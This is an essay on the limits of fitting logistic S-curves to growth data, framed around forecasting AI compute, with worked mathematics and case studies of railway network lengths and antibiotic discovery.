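# When S-curve saturation models apply to AI compute and algorithmic progress

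## What a logistic curve assumes and how much data it needs

An S-curve is a graph of growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 as a law of human population growth. Researchers have since fitted it to many other things, such as epidemics, computer sales and railway networks. More recently, people have applied it to artificial intelligence, sometimes by fitting it to data and sometimes only by reasoning that growth this fast must eventually slow down.

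Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. A saturation model of either one has to include the level at which growth stops. People fit logistic curves to estimate that level, but it is the parameter these fits estimate least reliably.

### From the equation to the curve

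Let x be the quantity that grows. If nothing holds it back, x grows in proportion to its own size, dx/dt = rx, and the result is an exponential with growth rate r. Verhulst added a brake:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling. When x is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and barely changes the growth rate. The bracket halves the growth rate when x is half of K, and stops growth when x reaches K.

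To solve the equation, collect everything containing x on one side. The fraction 1/(x(1 − x/K)) equals 1/x + 1/(K − x), so integration gives

ln(x/(K − x)) = r(t − t0)

where t0 is the constant of integration. The left side is zero when x is half of K, which means that t0 is the date when the curve passes half its ceiling. Solving for x gives the usual form:

x(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

The curve reaches its midpoint, K/2, at date t0. Growth per year, rx(1 − x/K), is a parabola in x that peaks at K/2, so t0 is also the inflection point, where yearly growth stops rising and starts to fall. The curve looks the same when rotated half a turn about this point, so growth slows after t0 at the same pace as it sped up before.

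The rise time is how long a logistic curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. The ratio x/(K − x) is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%. Its logarithm grows at rate r, so it rises from −ln 9 to ln 9 in ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r. Grübler (1990) uses the rise time in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, a history of transport networks, to compare how quickly different technologies grow. If r is 0.5 per year, the rise time is 8.8 years, whatever the ceiling.

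Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a logistic curve doesn't look like an S. The slope of ln x is r(1 − x/K), which starts near r and keeps falling, so the curve begins as a nearly straight line, with no visible slow start, and gradually flattens. There is no abrupt change at the midpoint, where the slope has dropped to half of r and at most one more doubling remains.

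Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the very beginning, so a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be on a simple logistic. The statistician G. Udny Yule made this point in a 1925 address. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints part of it alongside Verhulst's own text. Yule thought such a population might be moving from a slower cycle to a faster one, or might be a mixture of two populations on separate curves. The same test is easy to apply to AI. If a measure's trend steepens on a log axis by more than noise would explain, the measure is not following a single logistic.

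The term that slows growth is the least justified part of the logistic equation. Verhulst wrote that infinitely many hypotheses about how growth weakens were possible, and he chose the simplest, that percentage growth falls linearly as the population rises. The curve's symmetry follows from that choice, and Yule remarked that only experience could show how far it would hold. Other assumptions about how growth slows produce other S-curves, such as the Gompertz curve, which is asymmetric and reaches its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling.

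### Where a ceiling comes from

The logistic equation assumes a ceiling, K, but does not specify its cause. At least four things can cause a ceiling, and they have different implications for input supply, meaning the money, labour, materials, energy and research effort that produce the growth.

Adoption has a ceiling when the number of potential adopters is finite. Once every household in a country has a telephone, the number of households with telephones stops rising. The slowdown in this case has a real mechanism. Grübler, drawing on the sociologist Everett Rogers, describes adoption as social learning, in which people pick up a new thing from those who already have it. The pace therefore depends on both how many people have adopted and how many have not, and the logistic equation multiplies these two quantities. Once the market is full, further spending buys replacements and upgrades but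 adds hardly any new adopters, so a fall in investment at that stage normally results from the plateau rather than causing it.

A physical law or a mathematical proof can also cap a quantity. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a heat engine running between given temperatures, and any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs some minimum number of comparisons. Extra input brings smaller gains as the quantity nears such a limit, and no amount of input can move the limit. But a limit far above the present level has almost no effect on growth today. The limit also has to apply to the quantity in the chart, so a cap on engine efficiency doesn't cap the total horsepower a country installs.

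Some fields may contain a finite number of discoveries. If there are only so many useful compounds of a certain type, and researchers find the easy ones first, the total number found will level off as fewer remain. It will also level off if researchers move to other work. A chart of discoveries looks much the same in both cases, so showing that a field is exhausted also requires data on research effort. Few new discoveries are good evidence of exhaustion if effort is steady or rising, but weak evidence if effort is collapsing.

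Sometimes the measuring scale sets the ceiling, K. Nobody can score above 100% on an exam, for example. When scores flatten near the top, the underlying ability and the spending behind it may still be rising as fast as ever. K is known with certainty in this case, but it is a property of the exam and implies nothing about inputs.

It therefore matters whether a curve tracks adoption or performance. An adoption curve counts the people, firms or places that use a technology, and its upper bound is the number that could use it. A performance curve tracks how good a technology is, such as its speed, efficiency or cost, and the forecaster must find its bound separately, if it has one. When Grübler fits market shares, he can set K to 100% before looking at the data, since no technology can hold more than the whole market. A forecaster can't set K this way for the speed of an aircraft. Aircraft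 speed also has no shrinking pool of non-adopters to slow its growth, so it is unclear why performance should slow in the particular way Verhulst's equation assumes. Forecasters have tried other shapes. Grübler reports one that Floyd proposed in 1968 for technical performance, a skewed S-curve with its inflection at a third of the ceiling. The number of people who use AI can be treated as an adoption curve, but training compute and algorithmic efficiency have no count of potential users to bound them.

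An approaching plateau is also easy to confuse with slower exponential growth. Suppose two quantities are the same size, and both used to grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year but now grow at 0.25. If one is at the midpoint of a logistic curve, it can at most double. If the other has settled into slower exponential growth, it will be twelve times larger in ten years and will keep growing. When measured, the two have the same level and slope, and both have fallen below their old trend lines by a similar amount. A slowdown in inputs can easily produce the slower exponential. If a budget that used to double every year begins to grow by a fifth a year, whatever it pays for will probably slow down too, but that would not be evidence that the technology is close to a limit.

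### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Two logistic curves can have the same growth rate, r = 0.5 a year, but different ceilings, such as 100 and 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint in year 10 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint in year 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 15 | 92 | 550 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 |

In year 5 the two readings are less than 8% apart, so an observer with five years of data and 10% measurement error would have little basis for choosing between ceilings that differ tenfold. By year 8 the gap is about a third, which may be enough if the observer already knows the growth rate, r. If she has to estimate r from the same points, a slightly lower growth rate with a much higher ceiling can still fit the data reasonably well.

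K is hard to estimate from early data because it enters the equation only through the fraction x/K, which is still small. In year 5, this fraction reduces the growth rate by 7.6% on the lower curve and 0.8% on the higher one. To estimate K, the observer must detect that small reduction in a growth rate she can compute only from differences between noisy measurements.

Biologists who fit growth models also struggle to estimate the ceiling from early data. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that the early part of a logistic solution is an exponential, which has no maximum, so early measurements cannot identify the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated data from the early and middle phases of growth gave an extremely wide confidence region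 for the ceiling, although the ceiling was still technically identifiable. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* observes that a logistic has three parameters, so three perfect measurements would determine it. With a little noise, however, very different ceilings become possible.

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the curve is a logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They consider a brake that has no effect until the growing quantity reaches half its ceiling. The curve is a pure exponential up to that point, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements below it cannot distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

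Sandberg and colleagues find a similar problem in a more realistic model than a brake with a sudden onset. They simulate an epidemic in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%, that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings of those parameters produce the same case curve for 18 days, after which the curves diverge sharply. Sales of new products could easily behave the same way. If early enthusiasts differ from everyone else, sales to them can't be used to predict how many others will buy.

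People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to get a midpoint close to the present date and a ceiling of roughly twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the limit slows growth strongly from an early stage. Their best-known example is peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Since then forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent world peak while production kept rising. Some of them used methods other than a direct curve fit, so this is not a clean test of the logistic. Still, these forecasts of a world peak failed even though oil is certainly finite and the forecasters had plenty of data.

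### How much of the curve is enough

For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis simulated data from logistic curves, added random noise, and fitted a logistic to the result. They did this about 35,000 times, varying the size of the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and the error on each point is below 10%, the fitted ceiling should be within 20% of the true value. The abstract gives a confidence level of 90% for this rule. Grübler, who worked from an earlier version of the study, gives 95%, as does Modis in a later article.

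A forecaster needs data up to about the midpoint of an S-curve to get a usable estimate of its ceiling, and by then yearly growth has already stopped rising. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, acknowledge that as the data cover more of the curve, the forecast becomes more accurate but less interesting. In their simulations, when the data covered only the first 20% of the curve, a fitted growth rate 10% lower could go with a ceiling twice as high.

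The rule is also hard to apply because nobody can confirm they have reached the midpoint without knowing the ceiling. Fits to early data tend to place the midpoint at about today whether or not it is there, so a forecaster can wrongly conclude that the data cover half the curve and that the 20% figure applies.

John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (December 2025) reports a smaller trial using a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. Cook computed the curve at 16 random times between −5 and −2, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the parameters. He had planned to do this a thousand times and report the range of fitted ceilings, but the program failed to converge, even when he extended the data to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the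 program converged and the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Adding more points narrowed the ranges but did not make the failed fits converge.

Noise explains much of the apparent conflict between Cook's result and Debecker and Modis's rule. Cook's data reached the midpoint and his fit still failed to converge, but the rule requires errors under 10% on every point, and his errors were 5% of the ceiling. At time −5 the curve is at less than 1% of the ceiling, so his earliest points were almost entirely noise. Even at time −2 the typical error was about 40% of the true value. Whether a fit converges also depends partly on the program. One of Cook's readers instead tried a Bayesian fit, which always returns some answer, on 10,000 points from the left tail. It estimated the growth rate well, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly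 determined because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint matched the points about equally well.

Outside knowledge of a logistic curve's parameters can improve a forecast in ways that more early data cannot. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 trials, each with five noisy points from before the midpoint and a true ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. This gain is modest and somewhat overstated, since they had restricted the ceiling in advance to values between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Knowing the ceiling itself helps far more. Cook's reader pointed out that with the ceiling and growth rate both fixed, the left tail is enough to estimate the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from the epidemic literature that forecasts become reliable once growth has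 passed a third of its ceiling, but they would consider trusting it only where independent evidence sets that ceiling. Such evidence is normally available for market shares but rarely for performance.

### When the process is not logistic

Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data simulated from logistic curves, and so did Cook. The 20% error in the rule of thumb therefore accounts only for noise in the data. If the real process slows down differently from a logistic curve, or if its ceiling moves, the error could exceed 20% even if the curve appears to fit well.

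In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910. The fit was excellent, with a ceiling of 197 million and a midpoint at about 1914, just after the data ended. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the forecasts with later counts. The curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. Few thirty-year forecasts are this accurate. Refitting the curve with the new counts included lowered the ceiling to 184 million and moved the midpoint to about 1910.

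By the rule of thumb, this second fit should have been fairly reliable. The data extended thirty years past the supposed midpoint, to 71% of the supposed ceiling, and a national census surely has errors well below 10%. The true ceiling should therefore have been no higher than about 220 million. The population passed 200 million in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*, and was 341.8 million by July 2025, according to the Census Bureau estimate in WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US*. The 2025 figure is 86% above the 1940 ceiling, and the extra thirty years of data had moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

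Pearl and colleagues repeatedly stressed that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no serious change in the conditions of its growth, including economic and social conditions. This requirement is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can always treat a missed forecast as evidence that the conditions changed. Anyone using the forecast mainly needs to know whether conditions will change, and the curve doesn't help predict that.

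*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) runs into the same difficulty. Modis had by then fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years, by his own estimate, and he regards well-established logistic growth as the working of a natural law. He asks forecasters to have good reason for using the curve, meaning that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Without such a reason, he still accepts a good fit over a large section of the S as an argument in its own right. The census case suggests that he should not, because Pearl and colleagues had such a fit.

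Modis also warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, because the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noise makes this worse. His remedy is to fit the data several times with different weights, usually favouring the most recent points, and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He answered his critics that 18% was within the expected error, given a 10% uncertainty on each point. That may be right, but the expected error is only as reliable as the estimate of that uncertainty, which he concedes is rough for most series. When he returned to his data on AIDS victims after ten years, he found some of the old values restated by as much as 80%. Modis adds that forecasters who quote an error of 10% usually mean a confidence level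 of 68%, so they should expect to miss by more than that about one time in three.

A logistic forecast depends heavily on whether the curve is fitted to the amount in each period or to the running total. Modis shows one logistic fitted to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another fitted to its cumulative revenue. In the first forecast, quarterly revenue levels off. In the second, cumulative revenue levels off, so quarterly revenue falls to zero. Choosing between them requires deciding whether Microsoft is a permanent institution or a passing phenomenon, which the revenue data cannot settle. Anyone who fits a curve to AI spending or to the compute that developers use has to make the same choice.

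Modis's forecasts assume a condition on input supply, though he does not call it that. Marketers who saw his forecasts used to ask whether this was what would happen if they did nothing. He told them it was what would happen "if you keep doing the same type of actions that you have been doing." If rivals had launched powerful new products during the years covered by the data, the forecast already allowed for more launches, but it did not allow for a nuclear war. The condition is easy enough to apply to a firm with a steady marketing budget. It is much harder to apply when spending has multiplied many times over during the period of the data, because doing the same could mean either holding spending at its present level or continuing to multiply it, and the two would probably not produce the same curve.

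## Railroads: a network that levelled off

Railway length roughly followed a logistic curve for about a century and then stopped growing. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in England in 1825, and by about 1930 most industrial countries had as much railway as they would ever have. Grübler fitted logistic curves to the lengths of these networks. Unlike a market share, network length has no obvious upper bound, so he had to estimate the ceiling from the data.

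| Network | Fitted ceiling (km) | Midpoint | Rise time (years) | Actual peak (km) | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526,000 | 1891 | 54.5 | 483,000 | 1929 |
| France | 42,500 | 1876 | 47.1 | 42,600 | 1933 |
| Germany | 66,800 | 1882 | 57.0 | 63,400 | 1913 |
| Russian Empire | 73,900 | 1890 | 37.4 | 70,200 | 1913 |
| World | 1,323,000 | 1893 | 56.9 | 1,255,000 | 1930 |

All five fitted ceilings are within 10% of the actual peaks. However, Grübler published the fits in 1990, sixty years after the growth ended, so they were not predictions. Under Debecker and Modis's rule, an American forecaster would have had to wait until about 1891 to trust a fitted ceiling.

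Countries that started late tended to build faster, as Russia did, but usually stopped at a lower track density. Grübler, Nakicenovic and Schafer (1993) infer in *Dynamics of Transport and Energy Systems* that railways had an "opportunity window", and that countries which missed the main expansion would never build networks as dense as the pioneers'.

### The same data with a different curve

Grübler also tried the Gompertz curve, which has a different brake from the logistic:

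dx/dt = bx ln(K/x)

The percentage growth rate falls by the same amount for every extra kilometre of track on a logistic curve, and by the same amount every time the network doubles on a Gompertz curve. Growth on a Gompertz curve therefore slows much more gradually after the inflection point. A network at that point will eventually grow to 2.7 times its length, compared with twice its length on a logistic curve.

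For the United States, the choice between the logistic and Gompertz curves greatly changed the estimated ceiling. Using data from 1855 to 1920, Grübler fitted the logistic in three ways and got ceilings 11 to 14% above the actual peak of 300,000 miles. The Gompertz ceiling was 83% too high. All of these fits had an R-squared above 0.99, where R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. He also tried the Sharif-Kabir model, a more flexible family of curves, with five settings for how lopsided the curve should be. Those ceilings were 22% to 64% too high, though their R-squared values differed by less than 0.0003. R-squared was therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, even allowing for Grübler's warning that it is not fully comparable across his methods because he computed some of the values on transformed data.

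These were not early fits, either. On Grübler's logistic, the American network had already reached about 91% of its ceiling by 1920.

In Britain, the Gompertz curve fit the data from 1825 to 1912 best overall, because the network had grown unusually fast in its first decades. But when Grübler dropped the years before 1855, the logistic curve came closer to the true peak, overshooting it by 2 to 5%, compared with 9% for the Gompertz.

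Much of that fast early growth came from the way officials counted. British statistics covered only public railways, but collieries had been running horse-drawn coal wagons on rails long before the first public steam line. Adding estimates of these private lines makes the early network considerably larger and the whole curve less lopsided. Similarly, when France's first railway line, 17 km long, opened in 1828, the Loire coal district already had more than 140 km of horse railways. Leaving out a technology's precursors can therefore make the wrong curve appear to fit, and so change the ceiling that a forecaster estimates decades later.

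The fitting procedure can also force the estimated ceiling to be close to the peak. In a 2026 study of American streetcars, researchers collected track lengths from trade directories for 1894 to 1926 and found that the national total peaked at 80,660 km in 1918. They fitted a logistic only to the years up to the peak and did not allow its ceiling to be more than 5,000 km above the peak. The fitted curve had a midpoint in 1901, an R-squared of 0.89 and a ceiling of 84,208 km. Although this ceiling is only 4% above the peak, it is not good evidence of saturation, because the procedure would have excluded a ceiling of 120,000 km even if that had fitted better.

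The researchers set similar limits for individual states and cities. For states that peaked before 1926, the ceiling could be at most about 80 km above the peak, and in New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and most other large states, the fitted ceiling was at that limit. Without the limit, the fitted ceilings would probably have been higher. The recorded peaks show that streetcar networks did stop growing, and the fitted ceilings add almost nothing to that evidence.

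### What stopped the building

A country stops extending its railways when no remaining route seems worth the cost. Neither its area nor its population determines when that happens, so nobody in 1880 could have used them to work out the ceiling for the American network. In 1925 Britain had 16.0 km of railway per 100 square kilometres of land and the United States had 4.3, so at British density the American network would have been nearly four times as long. But the United States had more railway relative to its population, with 38.1 km per 10,000 people compared with 8.8 in Britain.

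Still, American growth probably slowed mainly because good new routes were scarce. *Transportation*, Cain's chapter in a statistical history of the United States, describes three building booms between 1868 and 1892. Federal and state governments encouraged construction by granting railway companies about 180 million acres of land. By 1899 every major American city was connected to the national system, so later lines mostly had to serve smaller places or compete with existing lines. Another boom followed in the 1900s, but companies built very little after 1920.

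Cars came too late to explain this slowdown. Annual growth on Grübler's curve peaked in about 1891, while the United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 458,000 in 1910. Grübler doubts that cars directly caused even the plateau of the 1930s, because until then they had mainly replaced horses and often carried people to and from stations. He suggests instead that railways had reached a "feasibility limit", but this describes the plateau more than it explains it.

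It also seems unlikely that railways stopped growing simply for lack of capital. At constant prices, the value of American railway lines and equipment grew by 2.9% a year from 1874 to 1884 and by less than 1% a year from 1915 to 1931, then shrank slightly until 1949. These figures reflect net investment, which excludes spending to replace what wears out. Gross investment remained substantial long after the network stopped growing, because such a large network needed constant renewal. In the 1940s, wear and obsolescence used up as much capital as the companies had added, on net, between 1870 and 1890. This continued spending is what one would expect if good routes were scarcer than capital.

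Regulation makes this conclusion less certain. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee railway rates. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers, United States* associates growing regulation with the end of expansion, and heavy regulation with a later lack of investment. Cain notes that scholars disagree about how much regulation contributed to the railways' decline. If regulators kept rates too low for new lines to be profitable, the network might have levelled off at a higher mileage under a different policy.

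The date of the American peak depends on how track is counted. *The Geography of Transport Systems* reports that route length, which counts a double-track line once, peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916. Grübler's series peaked at 300,000 miles in 1929, apparently because it counts parallel main tracks separately. According to *U.S. Railroad Route Miles and Revenue*, route length fell by about 1% between 1916 and 1921, while total track length rose by nearly 3%. Companies had stopped extending the network but were still adding second tracks, yards or sidings.

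Competition from cars, trucks and aircraft better explains why the plateau then turned into a decline. According to Cain, American railways carried virtually all intercity freight in 1900 but only 62% in 1939, and they lost passengers even faster. Railways had earlier taken traffic from canals in the same way, starting with passengers and mail, for which speed mattered most, then manufactured goods, and later much of the coal and iron. The American canal network shrank from about 7,000 km before 1870 to less than 2,900 km by the end of the century. Railways in turn lost passengers to cars and mail to aircraft, and had to rely increasingly on cheap bulk goods.

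The network kept shrinking even while American companies replaced steam locomotives with better diesel ones. They made the switch very quickly, with a rise time of 12 years and a midpoint in 1950.

Transport as a whole kept growing because each new network more than made up for the decline of the last. Grübler describes American canals, railways, surfaced roads and air routes as successive curves, with each network about ten times longer than the one before. Railways' share of the combined length began to fall around 1870, roughly half a century before railway length peaked. A falling share can therefore be an early warning of saturation, but only if the forecaster already knows which rival to include in the total.

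### Networks that outgrew the forecast

By 1913 the Russian network had reached 95% of its fitted ceiling, but it then doubled, from about 71,000 km in 1918 to 145,600 km in 1986. The Soviet government started a large new building programme in the 1930s, just as western countries were turning to cars.

Grübler accommodates this by adding a second logistic to the first, with a midpoint in 1949 and a combined ceiling of about 148,000 km. He leaves out the years from 1940 to 1955, when war disrupted the series. The second curve fits reasonably well, but anyone can add another curve once growth has resumed. The Tsarist data contained no sign of the renewed growth, because that growth depended on a later government's decision about what to fund.

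China is a harder case for Grübler's view that latecomers had missed their chance. He calculated that China would need more than twenty times as much railway to match the density of the core industrial countries in the 1930s, and called it "simply absurd" to suggest repeating that kind of growth. He seems to have used western European densities for this comparison, since the average for all his core countries, which included Russia and the United States, was only 2.0 km per 100 square kilometres.

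China's network grew from 146,300 km to 165,000 km between 2021 and 2025, according to People's Daily's *High-speed rail's rapid rise rolls on* (2026). Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026) reports that a further 1,625 km opened in the first nine months of 2026, which brings the total to about 166,600 km if no lines closed. This is about 1.7 km per 100 square kilometres, close to the old core average but only a seventh of Germany's density in 1925. Grübler was therefore right that China would not resemble western Europe, and he accepted that developing countries had good reason to build lines for bulk freight. But he also thought they were unlikely to build railways on anything like the scale of the industrial countries, and China's network is now longer than the Soviet one was in 1986.

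About two-thirds of the growth between 2021 and 2025 came from high-speed lines. When Grübler wrote, France's high-speed trains carried slightly more than 1% of the country's passenger traffic, and he regarded them as an early system whose design might not be final. He could hardly have estimated the length of a Chinese high-speed network from data on older railways.

The growth of China's rail network may now be slowing. The government plans to build about 15,000 km of new railway between 2026 and 2030, for a total of about 180,000 km, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The network grew by 18,700 km in the previous five years. The ceiling of a logistic curve fitted to these numbers would mostly reflect the government's targets. Railway investment was still rising slightly in 2026, so there is no sign yet of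 a funding shortage.

### Forecasts of decline

Grübler also fitted falling logistic curves to networks that had passed their peak. He called the resulting forecasts speculative but attached probabilities to them. He gave a 90% chance that Britain's network would eventually settle between 0 and 3,000 km, and that the American one would settle between 0 and 54,300 miles.

Grübler's curve for the decline of the British network has a midpoint in 1986 and takes 51 years to fall from 90% to 10% of the peak, which implies a network of about 1,100 km by 2025. The actual length in March 2025 was 15,747 km, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail infrastructure and assets* (2025). That is only about 6% shorter than in 1986 and five times the top of his range for the final size.

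This forecast had seemed reliable because a curve Grübler estimated only from data for 1928 to 1960 gave almost exactly the right length for 1986. But the network had not followed the curve in between. Rapid closures in the 1960s took it well below the curve, then closures almost stopped, and the curve fell to the network's actual length by the mid-1980s. Grübler treated the rapid closures as a temporary overshoot. In hindsight, the network had already settled near its new level, and the accurate forecast for 1986 was largely a coincidence.

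The American forecast was also too low. Grübler's curve implies about 73,000 miles of main track in 2026, whereas *Rail transportation in the United States* gives a system length of 136,729 miles. If that is route length, the gap is even larger, because Grübler's measure counts parallel tracks separately. *The Geography of Transport Systems* gives a figure close to the forecast, 93,150 miles for 2020, but it appears to cover only the largest railway companies.

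American railways abandoned 79,300 miles of route between 1950 and 2000. Deregulation in 1980 made it easier to drop unprofitable lines, and the surviving lines gained traffic from container shipping and coal. A declining network can level off well above zero if some of its lines stay profitable, but it is hard to predict from early closures how many will. Grübler assumed a floor of zero for his falling curves, and his 90% ranges allowed for errors in the data but not for a decline that stopped early.

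## Antibiotics: a plateau caused partly by falling effort

Antibiotic discovery also followed an S-curve, but drug companies gave up much of their search as the curve flattened, whereas spending on railways held up. The plateau seems to have arisen partly because few antibiotics were left to find and partly because fewer people were looking. How much each mattered depends on what is counted.

### Classes, drugs and compounds

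Antibiotics in the same class have related chemical structures and usually attack bacteria in the same way. *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* (Stennett, Back and Race, 2022) uses published literature to date the discovery and first medical use of 38 classes. The cumulative number of discoveries follows an S-curve. Researchers found 6 classes before 1943, 24 during the steep part of the curve from 1943 to 1962, and only 8 since.

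| Period | Classes discovered | Classes first used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1930 | 2 | 1 |
| 1930s | 3 | 1 |
| 1940s | 11 | 11 |
| 1950s | 12 | 6 |
| 1960s | 3 | 10 |
| 1970s | 3 | 1 |
| 1980s | 3 | 3 |
| 1990s | 0 | 2 |
| 2000s | 1 | 3 |

A logistic does not fit the curve very well. The count took 15 years to rise from 10% to 50% of the present total and another 29 years to reach 90%, whereas in a logistic the two periods would be equally long.

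The two columns also differ for recent decades. Since 1990 researchers have discovered one new class, but doctors have started using five. One of these, the pleuromutilins, was discovered in 1951 and first used in patients in 2006, so a chart of first uses places a 1950s discovery in the 2000s. A chart of discoveries is probably missing some recent ones, because it includes a class only after it reaches patients, which took a median of almost ten years for the eight classes discovered after 1962. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* (Parkhill and Johnson, 2024) names two new types of molecule, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, that were in late-stage trials or awaiting approval at the end of 2022. Neither belongs to any of the 38 classes.

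Sources disagree on the date of the last new antibiotic class. In *Recent advances and challenges in antibacterial drug development*, Silver (2022) gives 1984. Several earlier reviews gave 1987, and Stennett and colleagues point to the diarylquinolines, a class of tuberculosis drugs from 2005.

Discovery of individual antibiotics levelled off later than discovery of new classes. *Some Antibiotic Stagnation*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, criticises a popular chart that treats the cephalosporins as one antibiotic, although the class contains more than sixty. When drugs are counted separately, the number of new antibiotics spikes around 1980, and twenty new cephalosporins account for about half of the spike. Discovery still declines on this count, but less than the popular chart suggests. Most new antibiotics have continued to be variants of old classes. Parkhill and Johnson report 19 approvals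 in ten years, all but two of them from existing classes.

### A model in which effort follows success

A third option is to count every antibacterial or antifungal compound that researchers report, whether or not it becomes a drug. In *How many antibiotics are produced by the genus Streptomyces?*, Watve, Tickoo and Jog (2001) listed the compounds reported from 1947 to 1999 for *Streptomyces*, the genus of soil bacteria known to produce the most antibiotics. The number found each year grew almost exponentially for about 17 years, then rose more slowly to a peak in the 1970s. It fluctuated between 70 and 100 until the early 1980s and then fell rapidly.

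The cumulative count was S-shaped but much flatter than the best-fitting logistic. Watve and colleagues thought they knew why. A logistic makes early growth proportional to the running total, which is reasonable for a population that breeds, but they saw no reason why discoveries should depend on how many compounds chemists already had. They thought recent success mattered more, because it attracts funding and researchers. Their model is

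N(t) = r × N(t−1) × (1 − (X(t−1)/K)^Y)

N(t) is the number of compounds found in year t, X(t−1) is the total found through the previous year, and K is the number that the genus can produce. r × N(t−1) represents screening effort, which is proportional to the previous year's finds. The bracket is the chance that a compound the screen picks up is new, and the exponent Y controls how quickly that chance falls.

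In the simplest case, Y is 1 and the chance of novelty equals the fraction still undiscovered. If researchers have found 3,000 of 100,000 compounds, depletion has lowered their yield per unit of effort by only 3%. Suppose they now find 100 compounds a year and begin to cut screening by 10% every year. They will find only about 900 more, and the total will level off near 3,900. An S-curve fitted to that total would have a ceiling of about 4% of the true stock.

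However, this simple case understates depletion because it sets Y to 1, which assumes that all compounds are about equally common. Watve and colleagues expected a few common compounds and many rare ones. Searchers find the common ones first, so the chance of finding a new one drops steeply at first and more gently later. The best fit had Y at 0.27, r at 1.306 and K at 294,300. With that value of Y, finding 3,000 of 100,000 compounds cuts the yield by 39% rather than 3%.

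The fitted values also imply that depletion started the decline. Yearly finds grow only while r times the bracket is above 1. That product drops below 1 once researchers have found about 1,360 compounds, less than half a percent of K. By then, the chance of novelty has fallen by 23%. Fewer finds lead to less screening the next year, and so to even fewer finds. This feedback can end the search with nearly all the compounds undiscovered.

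Watve and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reduced screening, rather than exhaustion, was the main cause of the slowdown in the 1990s. Their model supports this for the later part of the decline. With constant effort, yearly finds would have fallen by only about 8% as the number of known compounds rose from 3,000 to 6,000, and that rise would have taken at least thirty years at 100 compounds a year.

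The conclusion depends on the ceiling, K, which the data barely constrain. A value of 150,000 fitted almost as well as 294,300, and the abstract gives only an order of magnitude, 100,000. With any of these values, the data covered a few percent of the ceiling, far short of the half that Debecker and Modis's rule requires. More seriously, Watve and colleagues had no data on screening effort. They inferred it from the previous year's discoveries, so in their equation any fall in discoveries counts as a fall in later effort, whatever the cause.

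Genome sequencing gives independent evidence that the stock of compounds is large. Kautsar, Zaburannyi and colleagues analysed about 170,000 bacterial genomes and estimated that chemists have characterised only 3% of the natural products those genomes potentially encode. *Streptomyces* had the greatest diversity. But a genome shows only what a bacterium might be able to make, and most of those molecules may be useless as antibiotics, so the stock of good drugs could still be small.

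### Finding the same compounds again

The best evidence for real depletion is how often soil screens rediscovered known compounds, such as streptothricin, first described in 1942. *History of the streptothricin antibiotics* reports that between 10% and 42% of the strains in various collections of actinomycetes, the wider group of bacteria that includes *Streptomyces*, produce it. *Effective approaches to discover new microbial metabolites in a large strain library* describes a recent screen of about 11,000 extracts for activity against two dangerous hospital bacteria, in which streptothricin and its relatives were the compounds identified most often. The paper estimates that laboratories have screened tens of millions of strains over the decades.

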